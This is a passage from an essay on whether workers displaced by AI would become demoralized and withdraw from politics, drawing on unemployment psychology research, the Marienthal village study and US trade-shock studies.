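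Some psychiatrists have applied ideas like Jahoda's to AI. Psychiatric Times' *Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (2026) calls a basic income "woefully inadequate" because survival is only one of eight needs that work meets. The commentary also claims that initiative and concern for others tend to deteriorate when rewards no longer depend on effort, but it offers no new data. The results that Paul and colleagues collected can't confirm the claim either, because they measured distress, anxiety, self-esteem and life satisfaction, none of which shows whether a person has stopped trying to influence anything.

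### Demoralization is not depression

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank introduced demoralization as a clinical concept to describe people who persistently fail to cope with problems that they and those close to them expect them to handle. *Modeling of demoralization in breast cancer* (2025) calls "subjective incompetence" the clinical hallmark of demoralization. People with subjective incompetence believe they can't do what a stressful situation requires, which leaves them full of doubt about the future.

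*Depressive Spectrum Disorders in Cancer* summarizes John de Figueiredo's work on how demoralization differs from major depression. People with major depression locate the source of their distress in themselves, feel guilty, lose the ability to enjoy things, and have no motivation. Demoralized people locate the source outside themselves and do not feel guilty. They can still enjoy things, though *A Systematic Review of Interventions for Demoralization in Patients with Chronic Diseases* (2024) adds that they can no longer look forward to anything with pleasure. They are as motivated as ever but don't know what to do.

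On this description, demoralization fits someone displaced by AI better than depression does. The accountant knows the cause is outside him, enjoys dinner with his family, and would gladly act if he knew what to do. He might be easier to bring back into politics than a depressed person, because a union organizer with a petition and a meeting date would give him the direction he lacks. Helplessness theory gives less reason for optimism, since a helpless person would expect the meeting to achieve nothing.

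Other definitions blur the distinction. One set of diagnostic criteria includes "giving up", and the review of interventions lists helplessness and hopelessness among the five dimensions of a standard model. If helplessness is part of the definition, finding that demoralized people feel helpless explains nothing. Much of this research also concerns people with cancer or other chronic illnesses. Political action can't remove a patient's illness, so these studies reveal little about whether demoralized people neglect political action that is open to them. Psychiatric Times adds that distress after job loss is often a normal response to a real threat, and that treating it as an illness can hide the problem that caused it.

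### From the laboratory to politics

The weakest part of the helplessness account is the step from giving up on one thing to giving up on politics. In animals, the effects of uncontrollable shock usually last only two or three days. In earlier work, dogs showed no helplessness if researchers waited 48 hours after the shocks before putting them in the box. In the 1967 experiment, five of the six most passive dogs still failed every trial when Seligman and Maier retested them a week later. But these dogs had already failed in the box, and Seligman and Maier suspected that it had become a reminder of their distress. The human equivalent might be someone who feels defeated whenever he opens a job-search website but still has energy for a town meeting.

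Helplessness can spread between tasks, at least within an hour or so. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that inescapable noise made students worse at anagrams, and that unsolvable puzzles made other students worse at escaping noise. But the students knew both tasks belonged to the same experiment. Hiroto and Seligman acknowledged that they didn't know whether the helplessness lasted after students left the laboratory.

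In a 1975 study that Abramson and colleagues describe, Roth and Kubal had students fail a test and then go to what the students thought was an unrelated experiment in the same building. Students who believed the test predicted their college grades did worse in the second experiment than those who thought the test was only part of a study of learning. The effects of failure seem to spread further when people believe the failure reflects something important about them. Losing a career matters far more than failing a test, so its effects might spread further too, but this study only measured how students did on puzzles the same day.

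In several other experiments, uncontrollable events instead made people try harder afterwards, perhaps because they wanted to regain control. In one, students who failed at problems labelled as increasingly hard later did better at anagrams than students who had not failed. Helplessness can also be easy to reverse. Klein and Seligman exposed people to inescapable noise, then gave them four or twelve problems they could solve. Afterwards, these people escaped noise normally. Someone who has lost a job but still coaches a team, repairs a car or wins an argument with the council has many such successes in an ordinary month.

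Voting fits the theory particularly badly. One vote almost never decides a national election, so the probability of the result a voter wants is practically the same whether or not she votes. By Seligman and Maier's definition, she had no control over the result even when she was employed, and she voted anyway, perhaps out of duty or habit, or because her friends did. Losing her job could weaken those motives, but it wouldn't change her control over the result. The theory is more relevant to activities where one person's effort visibly matters, such as organizing a strike, running a local association or complaining to an official until something changes. To show that helplessness causes political withdrawal, researchers would need to follow people after they lose their jobs and find out whether those who come to see job applications as useless also come to see petitions and meetings that way,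 and then stop taking part.

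## How much does unemployment harm people, and for how long?

Unemployed people have worse mental health on average than people with jobs, though most are not clinically distressed. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies comparing employed and unemployed people at one point in time and 87 studies following people over time. On measures such as depression, anxiety and self-esteem, unemployed people did worse by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average unemployed person is more distressed than about 70 percent of employed people. Psychological problems affected 34 percent of the unemployed and 16 percent of the employed.

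About two thirds of unemployed people therefore had no such problems, and some of the others would have had them even with a job. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing a job severely harms nearly everyone, although the 34 percent is not an estimate of how many people were demoralized.

Paul and Moser found that unemployment distressed men and blue-collar workers more than women and white-collar workers, and did more damage in countries with unequal incomes or weak protection for the unemployed. Many of the jobs that AI threatens are white-collar, so the average effect might overstate the harm from losing them. But white-collar workers may have coped better because they expected to find another job, and they would lose that advantage if AI could also do the jobs they would move to.

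These studies probably miss some of the people who matter most to the withdrawal claim. As Paul (2005) explains in *The negative mental health effect of unemployment*, the doctoral thesis that preceded the 2009 paper, most countries count people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it. The statistics therefore exclude people who have given up looking, and so does any study that uses the same definition.

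### How much of the gap does unemployment cause?

Some of the gap exists before anyone loses a job. Paul found that workers who later became unemployed were already 0.23 standard deviations more distressed than those who kept their jobs. Among people out of work, those who would stay unemployed were 0.15 standard deviations more distressed than those who would soon be hired. *A meta-analysis of unemployment risk factors for middle-aged workers* (Shiri, Poutanen and colleagues, 2025) found that workers with mental health conditions became unemployed at a 48 percent higher rate than others.

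Not all of this is true selection, because job loss can start to hurt people before it happens. *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour* (Upward and Wright, 2023) followed more than 5,000 British workers who lost their jobs and found that their job satisfaction fell beforehand as they became less secure. A worker who has heard that her factory may close will probably score badly in the "before" survey, and researchers will then mistake part of the harm for a trait she always had.

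Following people as they lose or find jobs gives a better estimate. In Paul's thesis, distress rose by 0.19 when people lost their jobs and fell by 0.35 when unemployed people found one. Paul attributes the difference to people's tendency to report feeling better the second time they fill in a questionnaire, even if nothing has changed. Distress also fell by 0.06 among people who had a job both times. Correcting for this makes the two effects similar, at 0.25 for losing a job and 0.29 for finding one.

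Newer reviews give similar numbers. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 longitudinal studies. Unemployment raised symptoms by 0.19 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.30), and finding work again lowered them by 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the comparison. Sterud and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) also used only longitudinal studies, and found gaps of 0.22 for mental health and 0.25 for life satisfaction.

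An effect of 0.19 is much smaller than the raw gap of 0.51. Suppose 16 percent of employed people have psychological problems, scores follow a bell curve, and unemployment worsens everyone's score by 0.19. The share with problems would then rise to about 21 percent, so unemployment would have caused problems for about five people in a hundred. The raw difference is eighteen in a hundred. In reality the effect probably varies from person to person, and the average could be small even if job loss devastates a few people.

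Plant closures should settle the matter, but they don't quite. In Paul's thesis, unemployed people in studies of closures and mass layoffs were 0.38 more distressed than employed people, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 in other studies, and the difference could have been due to chance. Paul and Moser took the closure studies as support for causation. But economists have since reached a more sceptical conclusion. Picchio and Ubaldi (2023), in *Unemployment and health*, collected 327 results from 65 articles. Fifty-eight percent showed statistically significant harm, and nearly all the rest showed no effect. The average partial correlation between unemployment and health was only −0.033, and it shrank as the methods improved:

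| How the studies dealt with selection | Average correlation with health |
|---|---|
| Controlling for recorded differences between people | −0.049 |
| Mostly comparing people with their own past | −0.020 |
| Comparing changes between groups, or using outside causes of unemployment | −0.010 |

The predicted correlation was close to zero or slightly positive for people who lost their jobs in plant closures. Picchio and Ubaldi conclude that the harm becomes negligible when researchers account for selection.

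Their numbers look smaller than they are, however. Few people are unemployed at any one time, and a rare condition can correlate only weakly with health even if it does a lot of harm. Roughly,

*r* = *d* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *r* is the correlation, *d* is the gap in standard deviations and *p* is the share of people who are unemployed. The average unemployment rate in the data was about 9 percent. The average correlation for mental health alone, −0.048, then corresponds to a gap of about 0.17, which is close to what Sterud and colleagues found. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that the psychologists and the economists disagree less about the average than they appear to.

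The lowest estimates still imply little harm, since a correlation of −0.010 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.03. But those estimates rest on 49 results, cover physical as well as mental health, and needed a large correction for publication bias. Individual studies also conflict. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a review, lists two that used the same survey of older Americans. One found no increase in depressive symptoms after business closures, and the other found an increase after involuntary job loss. A Belgian study in the same review fits Fryer's theory, since it found that people became more depressed when they became poorer, but not when they became unemployed.

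About a fifth of a standard deviation seems the most reasonable estimate of the causal effect of ordinary unemployment, though the effect could be smaller. It could well be larger for people who never find another job, and they are the relevant group if AI permanently removes economic roles.

### Do people recover?

Paul, Zechmann and Moser (2016), in *Psychische Folgen von Arbeitsplatzverlust und Arbeitslosigkeit*, summarize how distress varies with the length of unemployment in the 2009 data. Distress climbs steeply for the first nine months. In the second year it settles at a level lower than in the worst months but still clearly higher than among employed people. It may rise again after two and a half years, though few studies cover people who have been out of work that long.

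Gedikli and colleagues found a gap of 0.76 for people unemployed for more than a year or two, compared with 0.32 for the unemployed overall. The long-term figure fell to 0.53 when they left out two less reliable results. But distressed people find it harder to get hired, so those who remain unemployed for years were often worse off from the start. Paul found that distress hardly changed (0.03) in studies that followed the same people through continuing unemployment without any programme to help them. By the same bell-curve arithmetic as before, even a gap of 0.76 would leave about 59 percent of the long-term unemployed without psychological problems.

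Unemployed people whose distress stops getting worse may have adapted in very different ways. Paul, Zechmann and Moser describe two, which the psychologists Peter Warr and Paul Jackson distinguished in 1987. In constructive adaptation, people develop interests outside the labour market that give them some autonomy and a sense of competence. In resigned adaptation, they stop caring so much about work. A former machinist who now runs an allotment society and one who has stopped wanting anything might give the same answers to a questionnaire about distress, so a recovery in mood is weak evidence that someone is still trying to influence anything.

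In a German study cited by Paul, Zechmann and Moser, unemployed workers who had expected to find a job soon, but did not, later felt worse than those who had been pessimistic all along. Intensive job searching was also associated with slightly worse mental health. These findings fit the idea that repeated failure discourages people, and they suggest that giving up can be a relief.

Life satisfaction seems to recover only partly after unemployment. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used a survey that followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people became unemployed and then rose again, but on average it did not return to its old level, even after they had found new jobs. Researchers call this lasting loss scarring. People who had been unemployed before took a new spell no better.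 The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Employment affects psychological wellbeing* similarly reports that people gained less from moving into work than they had lost with their jobs. It suggests that people who have been unemployed may fear losing their job again.

The reviews of mental health do not show this asymmetry. Sterud and colleagues found that symptoms fell after re-employment by at least as much as they had risen. One possible reason for the difference is that people can stop feeling anxious and still judge, sometimes correctly, that their lives have turned out worse than they should have. In Upward and Wright's British data, people who had lost their jobs were still earning 20 percent less than a comparison group ten years later. What Works Wellbeing notes that the benefit of returning to work depends on the quality of the new job. Part of the lasting dissatisfaction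 may therefore be an accurate response to a worse job.

The harm from job loss depends a good deal on age. *Employment and well-being after plant closure* (Oesch, Köster and colleagues, 2023) surveyed workers from five Swiss factories two years and eleven years after the factories shut. Two thirds had new jobs after two years, and fewer than 5 percent were unemployed after eleven. Many younger workers changed jobs with fairly little harm, and workers close to retirement also recovered fairly quickly. Those in their late forties and early fifties had lasting difficulties because they were too young to retire early and, in many cases, too old to start again. Only 286 people answered the second survey, and machine operators were less likely to respond than managers, so the results may understate the harm.

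Switzerland also had plenty of jobs. Oesch and colleagues compare it with the French appliance maker Moulinex, which shut its factories in Lower Normandy in 2001, when unemployment there was around 8 percent. Two years later, only 32 percent of its former workers had jobs. A study that averages over everyone who lost a job will find little lasting harm if most of them soon found another. If AI closed off the other jobs too, the minority who never returned to work would be a better guide to the harm than the average.

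Distress can ease while people are still unemployed. Paul and Moser found that programmes for the unemployed reduced distress by 0.35 among people who remained out of work. That is more than most estimates of the harm unemployment causes, though people who join a programme may be more likely than others to improve. *Job Loss Due to COVID-19* (Arena, Collins and colleagues, 2024) found that depression and anxiety eased over six months among 374 Australians who had lost their jobs. But this group was self-selected too, as they had signed up for a trial and were on its waiting list. People tend to seek help when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better later anyway.

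### Control and free time

For the withdrawal claim, whether unemployed people still think their actions make a difference matters more than whether they feel bad. Psychologists measure this as locus of control, the degree to which people believe that their lives depend on what they do rather than on luck or other people. In *Biased by Success and Failure* (2018), Preuss and Hennecke used German survey data to test whether locus of control changed after workers lost their jobs in plant closures. People who were still unemployed felt less in control than before, but those who had found new work did not.

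This makes the loss of control look like a temporary state rather than a change of character. That is reassuring if unemployment is temporary, but the state could last as long as the unemployment does. A lower score might also be realistic, since someone no employer will hire does have less control over their life.

Paul, Zechmann and Moser report that unemployed people who believe they control their own lives tend to feel better, although feeling better may also strengthen the belief. Shiri and colleagues found that workers with little control over how they did their jobs became unemployed at a 30 percent higher rate than other workers. Past experience of control protects rats, and if it also protects people, those who lose their jobs often have less of that protection.

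*Time Use During the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) used the diaries of Americans from 2003 to 2010 to work out what replaced lost hours of paid work. About half of the time went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, about 30 percent to housework, shopping and other unpaid work at home, and only 2 to 6 percent to looking for a job. This gives little support to Danaher's hope that people would spend their free time on crafts and politics, although these people wanted jobs and had no reason to plan for a life of leisure. The figures don't show political withdrawal either, because someone who watches a lot more television still has time for a two-hour council meeting each month.

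Unemployed people's days are not necessarily miserable, either. For *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than employed people when doing similar things. But they spent more of the day on things that people enjoy more than work, so their mood over the whole day was about as good. In this respect they resemble demoralized people more than depressed people.

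### When many others are out of work

These results would be a poor guide to mass displacement if unemployment harms people less when more of those around them are unemployed, as Clark (2003) argued in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*. In British survey data, unemployed people felt better if more people in their region were unemployed, or if their partner was also out of work. The effect was strongest among men. Clark's explanation was that people feel ashamed of breaking the rule that adults should work, but less so when many others break it.

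A later British study by Flint and colleagues, summarized by What Works Wellbeing, followed 10,702 people in 347 areas over 17 years. Unemployment again did less harm where local unemployment was high, but unemployed people still had worse mental health than people in secure jobs.

If shame causes much of the harm, people would suffer less from losing a job as more people lost theirs. Multiplying the effect of unemployment today by the number of people AI might displace would therefore overestimate the total harm.

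But most evidence from outside Britain does not show this pattern. Picchio and Ubaldi found that unemployment damaged health more when the unemployment rate was higher, and suggest this is because people had less chance of finding another job. McKee-Ryan and colleagues (2005), in *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, combined 104 studies and found that the unemployment rate made no difference to the harm to mental health. Gedikli and colleagues tested the norm more directly by comparing countries by how strongly people believe that everyone should work. The gap in well-being was about the same in countries with strong and weak norms (0.22 and 0.20). But the gap in strong-norm countries became far larger when they left out one very large study, so the result does not settle the question.

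When unemployment rises, unemployed people could both feel less ashamed and have worse prospects, and the net effect depends on which changes more. The British studies compare areas within a single country, where welfare rules are the same and someone in a depressed town can still hope for work elsewhere. The reviews compare studies from different countries and years, which differ in many other ways, so they isolate the norm's effect less well.

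After mass displacement by AI, hardly anyone would have reason to feel ashamed of being unemployed, but few people could expect to be hired again. Both effects would probably be stronger than in any past recession. A secure income might make the loss of job prospects easier to bear, but it would not restore them.

The pandemic is the closest recent example of sudden job loss that nobody could blame on the workers. In the review *The impact of changes to work circumstances enforced by COVID-19 on anxiety*, seven of the eight longitudinal studies of job loss found that it increased anxiety. Lack of blame evidently did not protect people completely, though it may have reduced the harm. Most could also expect their industries to reopen.

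## What happened to towns that lost their work?

Marienthal, an Austrian village, is the best-documented case of a community that lost nearly all its paid work at once. Jahoda helped to study it long before she wrote about the latent functions of work. The village had 1,486 inhabitants and was about half an hour by train from Vienna. It had grown up around a textile mill founded in 1830, and the mill company owned all the houses. The workers were used to organizing. Soldiers put down their first strike for higher wages in 1890, and in 1925 all the workers joined a national textile strike. They had a party branch, a union, a library, a theatre club and a wrestling club. The mill closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930.

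*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what their team found in the town in the winter and spring of 1931–32. The researchers didn't want to appear as mere observers, so they handed out second-hand clothes, ran a free clinic, taught pattern design and joined the local political groups. They also compiled files on all 478 families, took down 62 life histories, and collected club membership figures, library records and election results. In 367 of the families, nobody had a job. Almost all of these lived on unemployment relief, and household incomes had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages.

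### Public life in Marienthal

Most of the village's organizations shrank, but not all of them:

| Activity | Years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the Workers' Library | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the *Arbeiterzeitung*, the Social Democrats' main newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Social Democratic Party membership | 1927–31 | −33% |
| German nationalist athletic club | 1927–31 | −52% |
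| German nationalist glee club | 1927–31 | −62% |
| Socialist child welfare group | 1927–31 | −25% |
| Workers' Cycling Club | 1927–31 | no change |
| Social Democratic cremation society | 1927–31 | +19% |

Cost doesn't explain the losses. The library had stopped charging for loans and had recently acquired the books of a neighbouring village. Organizations had cut their dues for unemployed members to almost nothing. The *Arbeiterzeitung* cost the unemployed only four groschen, yet it lost far more readers than a lighter paper with the same politics, which cost ten. Lazarsfeld (1932) reported in *An unemployed village* that people left newspapers unread even when they were free, and resigned from political organizations even when they charged no dues.

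This fits withdrawal, because people stopped doing things that they could still afford and had more time for. One local politician said he used to read the *Arbeiterzeitung* from beginning to end but now flipped through it and threw it away. The village park, once a source of pride, became overgrown although almost everyone had time to weed it.

The newspaper figure is less clear, however, because its dates vary. *When Men Eat Dogs* (McMurry, 1933) places the 60 percent fall between 1929 and 1931, but the book places it between 1927 and 1930. The mill was doing well from 1927 until mid-1929, so if readers were already cancelling then, the closure can't have caused the whole decline. The club figures also start in 1927 and have the same problem, while the library figures fit the closure better.

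Some of the former club members had not withdrawn either. The glee club had mainly attracted the mill's office staff, who moved away when the mill shut. Both German nationalist clubs were gradually merging with a new local branch of the Nazi party, so some of their members may have just changed organizations. Turnout stayed between 92 and 94 percent in the elections of 1929, 1930 and 1932, but voting was compulsory, so turnout is a poor measure of how much people cared.

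Several activities recovered. The theatre club put on only four productions in 1929, when people were afraid of starving, and ten in 1930. The wrestling and soccer clubs shut down and re-formed a year later. Jahoda and her colleagues concluded that the closure had caused a shock, but that life then settled at a somewhat higher level than people had feared. The theatre manager still complained that he had to force his actors to perform.

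Most of the groups that kept their members or grew saved people money. Cyclists got help with compulsory insurance, and the cremation society spared families the cost of a funeral. Jahoda and colleagues inferred that people now joined organizations more for financial benefit than out of conviction.

People also still wrote to the authorities, though often to report each other. Anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while on relief rose from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31. Three of the earlier accusations were unfounded, compared with 21 of the later ones. The researchers saw this as personal spite replacing politics. But far more people were on relief by then, so there were more to accuse. Neighbours also fed each other's children, and officials who had known the village for years thought people were on balance as public-spirited as before.

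Young people were especially hard to reach. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed, and one of the group's officials gave up politics entirely when he lost his job. The researchers offered a new pair of trousers as a prize for an essay on "How I see my future" and got fifteen entries. Few girls came to a gymnastics course held for them. Yet about fifty women came to the pattern design course, which was so popular that the researchers extended it. This fits the clinical description of demoralized people, who are willing to act but don't know what to do, better than it fits the idea that unemployed people stop responding to anything.

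### How people spent their time

The researchers hid behind a window and watched a hundred people walk down the main street around noon. Of the 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with five of the 32 women. Eighty-eight out of a hundred men were not wearing a watch. On their time sheets, men listed errands that took five minutes as their activity for a whole hour, and one wrote of the end of his morning, "In the meantime midday comes around." About a third of the men spent the morning doing nothing in particular, and two fifths spent the afternoon that way.

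Housework gave the women's days a structure, and their sense of time seemed intact. Many still wanted to return to the mill, and not only for the wages. One said she was not really alive when stuck alone between four walls. Jahoda's later theory can explain this, because housework provides structure and activity but little company.

The men's idleness was partly a result of the law. Anyone who did any paid work could lose their relief, and officials had stopped payments to a man who earned a little by playing the mouth organ and to a labourer who helped fell trees in return for firewood. Even a resourceful man therefore had good reason to do nothing, or at least to appear idle. The rule can't explain why people stopped borrowing library books, but it makes the time sheets a poor measure of what unemployed people would do if they could try things without risking their relief.

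Attendance at the Workmen's Club also suggests that the apathy was not total. About eighty men, mostly under 35, came on an average day to play cards or chess, talk and tell tall stories. The researchers counted such days as only slightly better than idleness. But the men still met regularly, so a union or party that wanted to organize them could have reached them there.

### Unbroken, resigned and broken families

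Jahoda and colleagues sorted families into four types. Unbroken families still made plans and looked for work. Resigned families kept a tidy home, cared for their children and felt fairly content, but had no plans or hopes. Families in despair also kept their homes in order, but were depressed and thought all effort useless. Apathetic families neglected everything, including their children. The book groups the last two types as "broken".

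The researchers' percentages vary greatly between publications:

| Source | Unbroken | Resigned | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarsfeld, 1932 | 14% | 47% | 39% |
| McMurry, 1933 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| *Marienthal*, the 100 neediest families | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| *Marienthal*, all families | 23% | 70% | 7% |

Lazarsfeld and McMurry presented their figures as describing the whole population, but those figures are close to the ones the book gives for the hundred families most in need of help. The team later decided that these hundred included every broken family in the village, which made 36 out of 478, or about 7 percent. They divided the remaining families into resigned and unbroken in the ratio they had found among the needy, roughly three to one. The well-known figure of 70 percent resigned is therefore mostly an extrapolation, supported by the researchers' impressions of families they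 had not studied as closely.

The researchers judged families by their housekeeping, mood and plans, so their classification does not measure political withdrawal. One father they classed as resigned still belonged to a party, though he took little interest in politics. A former head of the works council, whom they classed as unbroken, held a political post that kept him busy because everyone came to him for advice. This activity may have protected his morale, or he may always have been unusually energetic.

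Average monthly income per adult equivalent was 34 schillings in unbroken families, 30 in resigned families, 25 in those in despair and 19 in apathetic ones. Jahoda and colleagues expected families to slide from one type to the next as their relief ran out. That is plausible, but they did not follow families over time to check. Some of the poorest families already had problems before the closure, such as a husband disabled in the war who had never worked regularly and so could not claim relief.

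One man in despair had sent out 130 applications in his first year without work and received no replies. By the time the researchers met him, he was spending half the day in bed. His story closely matches learned helplessness, but he said he stayed in bed partly to save money on breakfast and heating.

### What the researchers hoped to find

The three authors were young socialists. Lazarsfeld had wanted to study how workers used their leisure. According to Migrant Knowledge's *Drifting Along*, Otto Bauer, the leader of the Austrian Social Democrats, called this "pretty stupid" at a time of mass unemployment. Marcus writes in *Austria* that Bauer suggested Marienthal to settle whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary; the study's socialist backers hoped for revolution.

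Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, places the Marienthal study within Austro-Marxism, whose followers wanted to use education and culture to create a model working class before socialism arrived. He argues that its researchers shared this goal but undermined it by finding that unemployment frustrated efforts to reform workers. Other socialists could then argue that the unemployed were "declassed" and as likely to turn reactionary as revolutionary.

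These expectations make the main finding somewhat more credible, because the researchers had no political reason to invent it. But they may also have affected what counted as decline. A socialist who believed in educating workers might see decline in a man who gave up the *Arbeiterzeitung* for cards and tall stories, while someone else might see a reasonable way to spend an evening. The study also allowed for few outcomes besides apathy and revolt. Russ (1990), in *Zwischen Protest und Resignation*, rejects a simple choice between the two, and unemployed people in Britain, Germany and the United States did organize in the same years.

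Lazarsfeld later found the methods embarrassing. In his 1971 foreword to the book, he admitted that the team had never stated how it chose people to study, had probably not chosen them well, and had devised its family types by intuition. The team also had no measurements of how fast people walked or how they spent their days before the closure. Its clearest comparison with other places came from schoolchildren's Christmas wishes, which would have cost an average of 12 schillings in Marienthal and 36 in nearby villages. The Marienthal children may have asked for less because they were resigned or because they knew what their parents could afford.

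Hunger is probably the greatest obstacle to applying the findings to a richer society. More than two thirds of the families who kept meal records ate meat once a week at most, and 45 percent of their suppers were just bread and coffee. The village's wrestlers, who were used to winning, were in such poor condition that they could no longer field a full team at the district championship. Hunger, as well as demoralization, may explain why people walked slowly and lost interest in newspapers. The Marienthal study can't show how people would behave if they lost their jobs but had enough to live on, or if the state guaranteed them work, as it has in a recent experiment there.

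Nearly everyone in the village had lost their job at the same time. Jahoda and colleagues thought party rivalries had cooled because people of every party were in the same position. They suspected that unemployed families elsewhere might despair even on higher incomes than the villagers had, if their neighbours were still working. By that reasoning, shared unemployment made people less unhappy, but it did not keep them politically active.

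### American towns and Chinese imports

Economists have since studied hundreds of places at once, comparing towns that lost their industries with similar towns that did not. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) divided the United States into 722 local labour markets. Some made furniture, toys or other goods that China began to export in huge quantities after 1990, while others made goods that China did not. A simple comparison could mislead, because American demand for a product might have fallen for other reasons. The economists therefore predicted each area's exposure from China's exports to other rich countries, which depended on what Chinese factories had become good at making.

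"The China Syndrome" (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) estimated that competition from Chinese imports caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Few people moved away from the places it hit. Wages fell there, and more residents became unemployed, left the labour force or claimed disability and other benefits.

Their later paper, *When Work Disappears* (2019), found that where competition mainly took jobs from young men, fewer people married or had children, more children grew up in poor single-parent homes, and more young men were idle or died early. In Marienthal, by contrast, most families stayed together and parents kept their authority, even though the village was far poorer. This may be partly because men in Marienthal had not fallen behind other men nearby, or behind the women, who had also lost their jobs.

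*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2020) compares deaths in US counties that were more and less exposed to a change in trade law. Until 2000, Congress had to renew the low US tariffs on Chinese goods every year, and if it had refused, tariffs would have jumped to levels set in 1930. Congress then made the low rates permanent. The most exposed counties were those whose industries would have had the most protection from the 1930 tariffs. Politicians had set those tariffs seventy years earlier, so the tariffs are unlikely to reflect recent local troubles. Deaths from suicide and related causes rose in the more exposed counties relative to the others, especially among white men.

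Car plant closures are a more direct test. Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) compared 29 manufacturing counties near car assembly plants that closed between 1999 and 2016 with 83 near plants that stayed open. Five years after a closure, opioid overdoses killed 8.6 more people per 100,000 each year than the trend in the other counties would have predicted, an increase of about 85 percent. The rise was largest among white men aged 18 to 34. Many of them would have been too young to have worked at the plant for long, so the closure may also have hurt people who had expected to work there.

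Even so, 8.6 deaths per 100,000 is about one extra death a year for every 12,000 residents. These deaths are a terrible loss, but too few to change how a county governs itself. They are relevant to the withdrawal claim only if, for each person who died, many others lost hope but survived.

### Despair or drugs?

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate of middle-aged white Americans had been rising since the late 1990s, while it kept falling in other rich countries. They called deaths from overdoses, suicide and alcoholic liver disease "deaths of despair" and found the increase concentrated among people without a university degree. They attribute the increase to the worsening of working-class life over decades, as good jobs, unions, marriage and churchgoing declined together, rather than to short spells of unemployment or the 2008 recession.

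Christopher Ruhm, another economist, objected that the drugs themselves had changed. In *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic* (2019), he found that drug deaths rose faster in counties whose economies did worse, but that economic decline explained less than a tenth of the national increase between 1999 and 2015. As the drugs shifted from prescription painkillers to heroin and fentanyl, the groups at greatest risk also changed.

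*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert et al., 2022) found further evidence that supply mattered. When the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996, a few states required doctors to fill in three-part forms to prescribe such drugs, and OxyContin's maker marketed it less there. Overdose deaths grew much more slowly in those states for the next two decades. A prescription form should not have made so much difference if economic despair had been the main cause.

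These findings are compatible with the car plant study. A closure could nearly double overdose deaths in the counties it affected and still explain little of the national total, because most counties never had a car plant to lose. The supply of drugs probably also helped determine how many despairing people died, since the same hopelessness would lead to far more deaths in a town full of fentanyl than in one without it. National overdose figures are therefore a poor measure of demoralization and of how many people have given up on public life. The studies of closures and tariffs are better evidence that losing local industry does serious harm, but they measure deaths rather than participation in public life.

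### When shared institutions close

Direct evidence on civic life in these places is thinner and mostly descriptive. *Rust Belt Union Blues* (Newman and Skocpol, 2023) examines the steel towns of western Pennsylvania. In the mid-twentieth century, union members there met in local halls, belonged to the same churches and ethnic clubs, and saw their workmates after hours. Many of these places and connections disappeared when the mills closed, even for people who still belonged to a union. Gun clubs and large evangelical churches became more important in some of the same communities, and the area's politics moved to the right. Some residents had joined different groups rather than retreating into private life.

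It is hard to know how much of the loss the mill closures caused. Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) found that Americans had been leaving clubs and associations since the 1960s, in prosperous suburbs as well as factory towns. To separate the effect of the closures from this wider decline, researchers would have to compare membership in towns that lost their industry with similar towns that kept it, as the economists did for deaths.

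Such comparisons matter because studies of individuals can miss harm that neighbours share. Suppose a mill closes, and the union branch that used to drive people to the polls closes with it. Turnout falls by seven percentage points among residents who lost their jobs and by five among those who kept theirs. A study that compares the two groups will find that unemployment lowers turnout by two points, and will miss the five-point fall common to both. The small effects that researchers find when they follow individuals may therefore be accurate and still understate what happens when a whole community loses its work.

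A town can lose a shared institution without its people despairing. Marienthal's workers had built a nursery school for their children, and it closed because they could no longer pay the teacher. They packed the toys carefully and stored them in a trunk at the club. A grant could have reopened the school, whereas the overgrown park needed only time and labour. Statistics on the number of local institutions would count both as civic decline, although the problems were different.

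Whether such places recover is also uncertain. Autor and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, found that total employment in the American areas hit by Chinese imports had more than recovered by 2019. But most of the new jobs were in services, and they went largely to immigrants and to young people who had been children when the factories declined. Few former factory workers took them. Newcomers could likewise revive a town's civic life while the people who had withdrawn stayed at home. It is unknown whether Marienthal's old organizations would have revived, because an authoritarian government banned the Social Democrats and all their associations in 1934.

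## Do people who lose their jobs vote and take part less?

After losing their jobs, people in Britain and Sweden become slightly less likely to vote, while people in Norway become slightly more likely to. The average change is two or three percentage points either way, though it is larger among young people in Britain. Membership of clubs and community groups seems to fall more than voting does. Two studies tested whether psychological changes were the reason people took part less, but these changes explained little of the decline in either study.

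### How much of the gap is selection?

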